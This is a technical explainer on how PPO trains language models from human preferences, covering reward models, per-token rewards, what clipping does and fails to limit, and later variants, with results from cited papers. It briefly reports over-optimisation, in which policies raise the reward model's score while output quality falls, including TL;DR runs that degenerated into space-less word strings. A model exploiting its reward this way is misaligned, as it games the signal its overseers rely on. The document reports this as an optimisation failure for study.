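# Proximal Policy Optimization with sparse and delayed human feedback: how stable is it, and where does it fail?

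## What does PPO optimise when the reward comes from human preferences?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. PPO first became well known for its use in games and simulated robotics. It later became the usual way to fine-tune language models on human judgements, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert recalls in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when ChatGPT brought RLHF to wide attention, people in the field largely knew that ChatGPT had been trained with a variant of PPO.

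When the reward comes from human preferences, PPO optimises the output of a second model trained to imitate human approval, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point of the model being trained. Whether PPO deserves its reputation for stability depends partly on this objective. Researchers mostly attribute the stability to PPO's clipped update, which removes the incentive to make any action much more or less likely than it was at the start of a training round. Some add that this makes PPO a good match for human feedback, which is scarce and slow to arrive.

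### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, a probability distribution over actions is called a policy, written here as $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The prompt plus the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and one complete response is an episode.

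*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the fit is exact. First, the action determines the next state, because the new token is added to the end of the text. Second, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which a computer can calculate and differentiate. Since every response ends, implementers usually leave later rewards undiscounted, so a point of reward at token 50 counts as much as a point at token 1.

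A game can award points along the way, but a reply gives no signal of its quality between the first token and the last. Many implementations therefore treat the entire response as a single action.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF normally has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set this template and introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

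The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model. A frozen copy of that model, called the reference policy, is kept to measure how far the model drifts during training.

Next comes the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and since every ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, one sitting produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team then trained a language model, its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, to agree with those comparisons. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ the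 one they rejected, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training minimises the average surprise at the choices people actually made:

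$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A pair of responses adds 0.13 to the reward model's loss when the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that one underlying scale of quality explains everybody's choices. This is a simplification, because the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

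In the last stage, PPO trains the policy against the reward model. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

### The reward for each token

The goal of the last stage is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. Here it compares the policy with the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. Ouyang and colleagues added this KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the text's true quality falls.

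PPO works token by token, so an implementation has to break this total into one reward per token. For a response of $T$ tokens the reward at token $t$ is

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

The old policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, is the copy of the policy that generated the response. As Shen and colleagues explain, implementations compute these rewards once, right after generation, and hold them fixed while the policy changes.

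Suppose someone asks for advice about a quarrel and the reply is "Talk to her", followed by the marker that ends the text. That makes four tokens. Let $\beta$ be 0.05 and let the reward model give the reply 2 points. With invented probabilities, PPO receives the following:

| Token | Probability under old policy | Probability under reference policy | KL term | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
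| Talk | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.020 | none | −0.020 |
| to | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000 | none | 0.000 |
| her | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.069 | none | −0.069 |
| end marker | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.014 | 2.000 | 2.014 |

The four rewards add up to 1.925. The end marker received a small bonus because the old policy gave it a lower probability than the reference policy did. Such bonuses are normal on single tokens, although the average penalty over the policy's own samples can't be negative. The first three rewards don't show whether those tokens improved the advice. Even if "her" was the word that made the advice good, it has the largest penalty in the table.

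*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern in a real run. The team rebuilt, with open code, an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR task). One of their logged summaries has a score of 4.50 at the end marker and only KL terms before it.

This kind of reward model does not give usable partial scores at earlier tokens, because the Bradley-Terry loss is applied only to its output at the end marker. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs at other positions were almost always negative and had no valid meaning. A response that never reaches an end marker has no defined score either, so Huang and colleagues' code gives it a fixed score of −1, which also discourages rambling.

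### The training loop and its four models

PPO alternates between collecting data and learning from it. At the start of each round, the current policy, now called the old policy, generates responses to a batch of prompts (512 in the TL;DR reproduction), and the code records the probability of each token. The reward model then scores each finished response, and the reference policy's token probabilities are used to compute the KL penalty. The score and the penalty are combined to give the rewards above.

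PPO then estimates advantages. An advantage measures how much better an action did than expected in that situation. The expectation comes from the value function, or critic, which is a learned predictor of the reward still to come. A formula called generalized advantage estimation combines the rewards with the critic's predictions to produce one advantage per token, and this step carries the final score back to "her".

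The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones, within the limits set by clipping. Sampling text from a large model takes a lot of compute, so PPO uses each batch more than once. Huang and colleagues made four passes over every 512 responses before sampling new ones. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice. A full TL;DR run processed a million responses in about 1,950 rounds.

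Clipping discourages large moves away from the old policy, which is updated every round, while the KL penalty discourages distance from the reference policy, which stays fixed. A policy can therefore take 1,950 modest steps and end up far from where it began, and only the KL penalty increases with that total distance.

This requires four models in memory. The policy and the critic are trained, while the reward model and the reference policy stay frozen. The old policy doesn't need a fifth copy because its recorded probabilities are enough. Memory use is still considerable because the critic and the reward model are also language models. Huang and colleagues had to move the reference policy and the reward model out of GPU memory to train their largest policy, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of only 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter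 policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a full-size reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the critic.

### What is sparse, and what is delayed

"Sparse" human feedback may mean that there are few human judgements, or that each response gets only one score. These two kinds of sparsity affect PPO very differently.

The TL;DR training set holds 92,858 human comparisons. The PPO run that followed used a million responses, more than ten for each comparison, and the reward model scored every one. A shortage of human labels therefore makes the reward less accurate but never leaves a response without one. PPO still gets only one score per response, which in the TL;DR task it has to spread over as many as 53 tokens. Collecting more comparisons between whole summaries would not change that.

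Outside language models, the buffer isn't always there. *Palpation Alters Auditory Pain Expressions with Gender-Specific Variations in Robopatients* (2025) used PPO with sparse yes-or-no feedback from people interacting with a robotic patient. The paper justifies this choice by PPO's sample efficiency and the stable convergence that clipping brings. Stable convergence doesn't imply sample efficiency, however, and the efficiency claim is contestable. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), which deals with language models, describes PPO as potentially very inefficient because the policy has to generate fresh samples between updates.

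Feedback can be "delayed" in more than one sense. In the most literal sense, the score arrives only at the end of the response. For example, the policy chooses "Talk" and receives the score three tokens later. This is a common problem in reinforcement learning, and PPO addresses it with the critic and the advantage estimate.

The labels also lag behind the policy they help to train. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT involved responses from supervised models, and only some involved responses from models already trained with PPO. As training continues, the policy's text becomes less like the text that people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can collect new comparisons on the latest policy, then retrain the reward model and run PPO again. Huang and colleagues attribute their reward models' lower accuracy on the TL;DR validation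 set to unfamiliar material, as the training comparisons cover 47 pairings of models and the validation comparisons cover 241.

The longest delay is between a response and its consequences. A rater may like a confident laptop recommendation today, and the buyer may learn only next month that the laptop can't run the software they bought it for. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that when raters don't see everything relevant about the state of the world, the quality of a response is no longer a function of what they see, and a reward model fitted to their labels can't recover it. *RLHS* (2025) tries simulating what happens after the response and collecting the rating in hindsight. Models trained with ordinary RLHF achieved higher immediate satisfaction, but those trained on hindsight ratings did better on later ratings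 and on true utility. This suggests that when raters are asked affects what the policy learns.

PPO has no mechanism to account for old labels or unseen consequences. In both cases, it receives a reward at the last token without delay, but the reward may be wrong, and the algorithm cannot distinguish it from an accurate one.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Surveys often describe PPO as stable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write that PPO "improves stability by restricting the size of each policy update". Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), in *RLHF*, describe the clipped objective as penalising large policy changes, "thereby enhancing stability". Neither passage defines stability, which can mean at least three things that require different evidence.

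Stability may mean small updates, so that after a round of training the policy still assigns roughly the same probabilities as the old policy did. Clipping is designed to encourage this directly. One can check it from the probability ratios (each token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one) without knowing whether the text is any good.

Stability may mean that training doesn't collapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how collapse can happen when a method doesn't limit the step size. One unlucky batch pushes the policy into a region where it writes garbage, the garbage earns low rewards, the next gradient makes the policy worse, and the run never recovers. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* claims that clipping "averts catastrophic shifts in language generation". That is a causal claim about whole training runs, and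 it doesn't follow from the size of single updates alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the more modest claim that PPO is "stable enough to train".

RLHF can produce confirmed gains, where the reward goes up and people who read the output agree that it has improved. Contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3 85% of the time, although that figure reflects the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and PPO.

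In the TL;DR reproduction, a higher reward did not always mean better summaries. Two runs of the smallest policy, with one billion parameters, drifted unusually far from the reference policy but still earned a higher total reward, even with the KL penalty included. Huang and colleagues remark that nothing was wrong with these runs as optimisation. But the summaries had degenerated into long strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5, which stood in for human judges, preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time. The best policy with 6.9 billion parameters, trained with the same clipping range, won nearly 80% of its comparisons.

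## What does the clipped update limit, and what does it leave free?

Within one round of training, clipping limits how much the policy can gain by making a sampled token much more or much less likely. The token's probability can still move outside the clipping range, and clipping barely constrains the probabilities of other tokens. It also doesn't limit the total change over training, because the range is re-centered on the current policy each round. In simulated robotics, researchers have repeatedly measured changes far outside the range. They disagree about whether training needs clipping at all, and much of that disagreement seems to be due to the learning rate, the setting that scales every gradient step.

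### Why reusing a batch is risky

A gradient describes the effect of a small change to the policy that produced the data. PPO's first step on a batch starts from that policy. By the second step the policy has changed, and after four passes over the batch it may have changed a good deal.

Standard policy gradient methods avoid the problem by taking one step and then sampling again. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on the same data often lead to "destructively large policy updates". If "her" has a positive advantage in the earlier reply "Talk to her", every pass over the batch raises its probability, and nothing in the basic objective stops the increase before the probability reaches 1, so one lucky sample can change the policy a great deal.

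To reuse data at all, a method has to correct for the fact that another policy generated them. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the correction is the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the old policy gave "her" a probability of 0.40 and the current policy gives it 0.50, the ratio is 1.25. The sample then counts 1.25 times, because the current policy would produce the word that much more often. Weighting each estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ in this way gives the surrogate objective, which stands in for the reward that the current policy would earn:

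$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\big]$$

The ratio corrects only for the choice of the next token. The text before that token still comes from the old policy. If the current policy would begin its replies differently, the batch contains too few of the partial replies it would produce, and the surrogate objective becomes a poor guide to whether an update improves the policy.

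A theorem from 2015 puts a price on this error. In the form in which Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, restate it, the true expected return $J$ of a new policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\mathrm{pred}}(\pi) - \frac{4\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D_{\max}^2$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the return that the surrogate predicts, and $A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest advantage. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. $D_{\max}$ is the total variation between the two policies (the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others) in the state where they differ most. As long as the predicted gain exceeds the last term, the new policy is better than the old one. This guarantee is the theoretical basis of a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy within which the old data remain informative.

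The guarantee is very conservative. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so if that advantage is 1, moving one percentage point of probability in one state can lower the guaranteed return by almost four points. With undiscounted rewards, the usual choice for language models, the denominator is zero and the bound in this form gives no guarantee. Practical algorithms still keep the new policy close to the old one, but practitioners choose the distance by experiment.

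### TRPO's constraint on the whole distribution

Schulman's earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), writes the idea down as a constrained problem:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\big] \le \delta$$

TRPO's constraint measures distance from the old policy, unlike RLHF's KL penalty. It covers every action available in a state, including unsampled ones. TRPO averages this distance over the states in the batch because the worst case over all states would be impossible to compute.

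Theory would suggest subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective. Schulman and colleagues explain that TRPO instead sets a hard limit on the divergence because no single multiplier works well across problems, or even throughout one training run. The limit, $\delta$, also needs tuning. In later experiments on three robot tasks, its best values ranged from 0.04 to 0.13.

TRPO's optimization problem takes a lot of computation to solve. TRPO approximates the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic, then finds the step with the conjugate gradient algorithm, an iterative solver. It also doesn't work with dropout (random noise inside the network) or with a network that shares weights between policy and critic. PPO was designed to get similar behaviour from ordinary gradient steps.

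### The clipped objective

PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function raises any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ to $1-\epsilon$ and lowers any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With the common choice $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

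Suppose a token has an advantage of +1. At a ratio of 1.1, both terms equal 1.1, and raising the token's probability further still improves the objective. At 1.3, the terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum stays at 1.2 however high the ratio goes, so the gradient for this token is zero. At 0.7, the terms are 0.7 and 0.8. The minimum is the unclipped 0.7, so the gradient still pushes the probability up. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient is zero when the ratio is below 0.8 but remains active when it is above 1.2.

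| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | On, raises the probability | On, raises the probability | Off |
| Negative | Off | On, lowers the probability | On, lowers the probability |

Clipping therefore acts only on tokens that have already moved far in the direction their advantage favours. A token that has moved far in the wrong direction, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, keeps its gradient, which can move it back. The minimum in the formula preserves this gradient. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping without the minimum. A good action whose ratio had fallen below 0.8 then had no gradient to raise it again, and training failed on all the robot tasks tested.

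PPO's clipped objective takes a minimum, which makes it a lower bound on the surrogate objective. The surrogate may be higher than the true return once the policy has changed, so the clipped objective isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the policy's performance, though the introduction of the 2017 paper describes it as one. TRPO's theory subtracts a term to cover this error. PPO's objective has no such term, so it doesn't inherit the guarantee of improvement.

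### One band, very different changes

PPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and the same ratio can mean a trivial or a drastic change in probability. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops providing an incentive to raise a token's probability at 0.012 if it started at 0.01, and at 0.6 if it started at 0.5. A token that starts above about 0.83 never reaches the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability would exceed 1.

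To compare these moves, treat the choice as having two outcomes, this token or anything else. If the probability goes from $p$ to $q$, the KL divergence is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Probability under old policy | Probability at the upper edge | KL divergence at the edge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.00018 |
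| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0020 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | none | no limit |

Measured by KL divergence, the same band permits a change a thousand times larger for a token at 0.80 than for one at 0.01. A token going from 0.90 to 0.999 has a ratio of only 1.11, well inside the band, but the combined probability of all other tokens falls from 0.10 to 0.001, and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. The band allows only very small absolute changes in the probability of unlikely tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that this can hinder learning of the best action if the policy rarely chooses it at first, which matters when high rewards are rare.

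The band also doesn't apply to tokens that the old policy didn't sample. Suppose the old policy gives the next word a probability of 0.5 for "her", 0.3 for "him" and 0.2 for "them", and it samples "her". The current policy could keep "her" at 0.5, cut "him" to 0.001 and raise "them" to 0.499. The ratio of the sampled word would be 1, but the KL divergence would be about 1.5 nats, roughly 75 times the divergence from moving a word from 0.5 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence in a state can be infinite even if the sampled action's ratio stays within the band.

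Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that this theorem concerns an extreme case, a single data point, whereas PPO trains on large batches. They also argue that total variation is the better yardstick, and it is the one that appears in the 2015 guarantee. The average total variation is exactly half the average distance of the ratio from 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\,|\rho - 1|\,\big]$$

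If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the policy would move at most 10% of its probability in an average state. This bound is a sensible reason to monitor ratios, and it addresses the objection that the KL divergence can be infinite.

However, the formula averages over every choice the old policy could have made, while a batch contains only one choice per position. If the context in the example came up repeatedly, about three in ten samples would contain "him" and show that its probability had collapsed. In language, most contexts longer than a few words come up only once, so PPO depends on similar contexts elsewhere in the batch to reveal the change.

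### How the policy gets past the band

The total variation argument assumes that the ratios stay in the band, but PPO does not enforce this. At the start of each round, the current and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first gradient step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, conclude that the size of this step depends on the steepness of the objective and the optimiser settings, and that the step can take the policy arbitrarily far outside the trust region. Some language-model training takes only one step per batch, so clipping never acts.

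Clipping can act on later steps, but removing a token's gradient doesn't fix its probability, because all tokens share the same weights. Suppose "her" has reached a ratio of 1.25 in one reply and no longer contributes to the update. A similar reply in the batch also contains "her", with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.1. The gradient from the second reply changes weights that affect both, so the probability of "her" keeps rising in the first.

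Wang and colleagues state the condition exactly. Take a token whose gradient clipping has switched off, and let $\nabla \hat{L}$ be the gradient of the objective for the whole batch. If

$$\langle \nabla \hat{L},\, \nabla \rho_t \rangle\, \hat{A}_t > 0$$

then any sufficiently small step along $\nabla \hat{L}$ moves the token's ratio further outside the band. The expression is positive when the rest of the batch pulls in the direction that this token's advantage already favoured. In a count over a million samples from their benchmark tasks, the condition held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum add to the effect, because they carry part of earlier gradients forward after clipping has switched a token off.

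The more passes PPO makes over a batch, the more chances the probability ratios have to leave the clipping range. Sun and colleagues trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero and a clipping range of 0.9 to 1.1, the range with which PPO scored best. The ratios still varied from about 0.007 to 4.5, and they grew without bound as the number of passes increased.

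Changes within the band also compound, because each round's band is set relative to that round's old policy. If a token reached the upper edge every time, its probability would grow by a factor of $1.2^{38}$, or about 1,000, in 38 rounds, enough to go from 0.0005 to roughly 0.5. At the lower edge of 0.8, a fall by the same factor takes only 31 rounds, and the TL;DR run had far more rounds than that. TRPO has the same property because it measures distance from the latest old policy.

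### What happens when researchers remove clipping

The best-known evidence for clipping comes from the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. Schulman and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million time steps per task. They rescaled each task's scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
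|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Band from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | Band from 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | Band from 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.70 |
| KL penalty, adjusted between rounds | Three targets | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| KL penalty, constant | Four strengths | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| None | | −0.39 |

The KL penalties in this table penalize the new policy for moving away from the old one. They did nearly as well as clipping, so the result is stronger evidence for limiting the update in some way than for clipping in particular. The unclipped version's average of −0.39 is negative because of one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, on which it ended up far worse than a random policy. Scores have no lower limit, so one very bad result can pull down the average of all seven tasks.

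The team searched for good clipping ranges and penalty sizes but kept the other settings the same for every objective, so the unclipped version used the same learning rate as the others. This is a fair test of whether clipping had an effect, but it can't show whether lowering the learning rate would have worked as well.

Engstrom and colleagues ran a test closer to that second question. They noticed that OpenAI's PPO code contained nine details that the 2017 paper had described only in passing or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and initialising the networks in a special way. TRPO's code had none of them. They therefore trained each algorithm with and without these details, added a version of PPO without clipping, and tuned the settings of each. They trained at least 80 agents for every figure below.

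| Algorithm | Limit on the update | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | Clipping | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | None | Tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL constraint | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL constraint | Tuned | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the extras changed the average reward by up to 557 points on Walker2d, 421 on Hopper and 444 on Humanoid. Switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 242, 99 and 224 points, respectively. On Humanoid, TRPO with the extras beat standard PPO by a wide margin. Much of PPO's original advantage over TRPO therefore came from details unrelated to clipping.

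PPO still trained well without clipping. Engstrom and colleagues say that it often matched the standard version, which is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, where the confidence intervals overlap. On Walker2d it scored 13% less and the intervals don't overlap. The unclipped agents' updates were still limited by other means. According to the paper's appendix, these agents used policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than those of standard PPO, and all of them capped the size of the gradient, which the tuned PPO agents did not.

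The same study measured how far the policies moved on Humanoid. The largest ratios in PPO's batches consistently exceeded 1.2, but the mean KL divergence between successive policies stayed under control, at levels comparable to TRPO's limit of 0.07. This is possible because the largest ratio comes from a single extreme sample, while the mean KL divergence reflects all the samples. With the extras, PPO's KL divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell; without them, it kept climbing. Both versions used the same clipping, so something else was setting the size of the updates. The agents in the study were well tuned, and the KL divergence may not stay under control in a first attempt with untested settings.

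Wang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When they removed clipping or widened the band to between 0.4 and 1.6, performance fluctuated wildly and PPO failed on all the control tasks. They call clipping "critical and indispensable", even though their measurements show that it does a poor job of keeping ratios inside the band. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of ratios lay outside the band at the end of a round, and the maximum ratio exceeded 4 on every task.

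The learning rate is the most likely explanation for the conflict. Wang and colleagues list a single rate of 0.0003 for the control tasks, close to the rates at which Engstrom and colleagues found standard PPO to work best. Their unclipped version was also plain A2C, a simpler policy gradient method. Removing clipping is harmful at a learning rate chosen for PPO, but PPO can do without it on some tasks when the rate is several times lower and the other settings are tuned to match. None of these studies varied the learning rate and the clipping together while holding everything else fixed, which would settle the question more directly.

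On this reading, clipping lets a practitioner take larger steps, or more of them, before training breaks down. This is especially useful when samples are hard to collect and there is pressure to reuse every batch. Clipping doesn't guarantee that training won't break down, and a team that already uses very small steps may gain little from it.

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on 49 Atari games with ACER, a more complicated algorithm that reuses older data. PPO's advantage was more in how quickly it learned than in its final performance. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER, but over the last 100 episodes ACER won 28 games and PPO 19.

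### What later variants change

If clipping fails to keep the ratios near 1, one remedy is to stop training on a batch before they move too far. Sun and colleagues did this in Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), which trains on the surrogate objective without clipping. They measured the ratios' average distance from 1 during training. Once it exceeded a threshold, usually 0.25, they discarded the batch and sampled a new one.

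ESPO clearly beat PPO on Ant, Walker2d and two humanoid tasks, and on three harder humanoid tasks from another benchmark. The PPO baseline was reasonable, with a clipping range chosen from many candidates and a decreasing learning rate. Adding early stopping to PPO while keeping clipping also did much better than PPO alone on several tasks, which suggests that the number of steps matters at least as much as the shape of the objective. ESPO's gains were less uniform against PPO with ten parallel workers. On Ant, this version of PPO beat ESPO with one worker and matched ESPO with ten. Each result comes from five runs, and ESPO is sensitive to its threshold.

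Other variants keep the fixed number of passes but replace the flat part of PPO's objective, which only removes the incentive to move further, with a slope that pushes the policy back. Wang and colleagues' Truly PPO checks the KL divergence in each state and, when it exceeds a limit and the objective has improved, subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence. In their results, Truly PPO scored about 15% higher than PPO on Hopper and 25% higher on Walker2d. The two were close on easier tasks such as Reacher, and Truly PPO did slightly worse on Swimmer.

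Xie and colleagues use an even simpler formula, which they call Simple Policy Optimization (SPO):

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\rho_t\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}\,(\rho_t - 1)^2\Big]$$

For a token with an advantage of +1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this objective rises until the ratio reaches 1.2 and falls after that. At 1.3 its slope is −0.5, so the token's own gradient pushes the ratio back towards 1.2. In PPO the slope at 1.3 is zero, so only gradients from the rest of the batch affect the ratio.

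SPO does control the ratios. With seven-layer policy networks, the average distance of PPO's ratios from 1 peaked at between about 100 and 4,000, depending on the task, while SPO's never exceeded 0.2. SPO also got higher rewards than PPO on all six tasks. With three layers, each method did better on three tasks. On the three where PPO did better, its ratios were more than twice as far from 1 as SPO's, so tighter control didn't always bring higher rewards. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that performance generally rose as the restriction got stronger.

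PPO's failure in the seven-layer networks may have had more to do with the settings than with depth. Xie and colleagues made the networks deeper but changed nothing else, so they kept settings that had suited PPO at the smaller size. The TL;DR reproduction showed that PPO can train language models, which have many more than seven layers. A lower learning rate might have made PPO work in the deeper networks too, but the comparison would have to be rerun to find out.

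*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that PPO's gradient equals the gradient of the plain surrogate plus a KL-type term with its own coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero for samples whose PPO gradient is on and $-\rho_t\hat{A}_t$ for those whose gradient is off, which exactly cancels their contribution. The identity holds at every step, except when a ratio is exactly on an edge of the clipping band.

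In the experiments, the rewritten objective produced the same learning curves as PPO on every task. This confirms that the code matches the algebra, but it isn't separate evidence for clipping, because the coefficient is defined to reproduce clipping. "Penalty" is also a somewhat loose term here, since the coefficient is negative for good actions and positive for bad ones, whereas a true KL penalty always has the same sign.

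Colletti and Holzinger's comparison with ordinary KL penalties is more informative. These penalties apply one coefficient to the entire batch, either fixed or adjusted between rounds. On Ant, agents scored 2,193 on average with clipping, 16 with the fixed penalty and 159 with the adaptive one. On Humanoid, the averages were 660, 342 and 553. Their explanation is that a coefficient strong enough to restrain the few samples whose updates go too far also restrains all the others. On the remaining tasks, the penalties did about as well as clipping, though small differences mean little with only five runs per task.

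These variants improve control over the later steps within a round, but they all share two of PPO's gaps. First, they leave the first step on each batch as unconstrained as in PPO, because at a ratio of 1 the penalties in Truly PPO and SPO contribute no gradient and ESPO has no change to measure yet. Second, they measure change from the latest old policy, so they don't limit drift over many rounds.

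It is hard to judge from these experiments whether their gains would hold up elsewhere. Each method's inventors ran the comparison that favoured it, on simulated robots or Atari games. Xie and colleagues did include several of Wang and colleagues' variants among their baselines, and reported that SPO led on nearly all summary measures. Baseline scores also vary between studies. After a million steps on HalfCheetah, standard PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored about 4,600 in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 1,955 in Colletti and Holzinger's. The two teams used different code and averaged over different parts of training, but the gap is much larger than the 12% that Truly PPO gained over PPO on the same task.

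## Is clipping well suited to rare but informative rewards?

Clipping is only partly suited to rare rewards. It makes it safer to take several gradient steps on one batch, which helps when scored samples are expensive. But it slows learning from an unexpected reward equally whether that reward is correct or mistaken, and it doesn't make rare successes more likely to be sampled. In small test problems and in the training of reasoning models, a fixed clipping range has also favoured common actions over rare ones with higher rewards.

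### The argument and who makes it

Suppose a policy usually gives mediocre advice but writes an excellent reply once in a hundred tries. The argument for PPO is that it can learn from these rare successes without relying too heavily on any one of them. Scored replies take money or computing time to produce, and clipping lets a team train on each batch several times. It also limits how much the policy changes in response to any single score, which is useful because a surprising score may be a fluke and shouldn't override a policy that already works.

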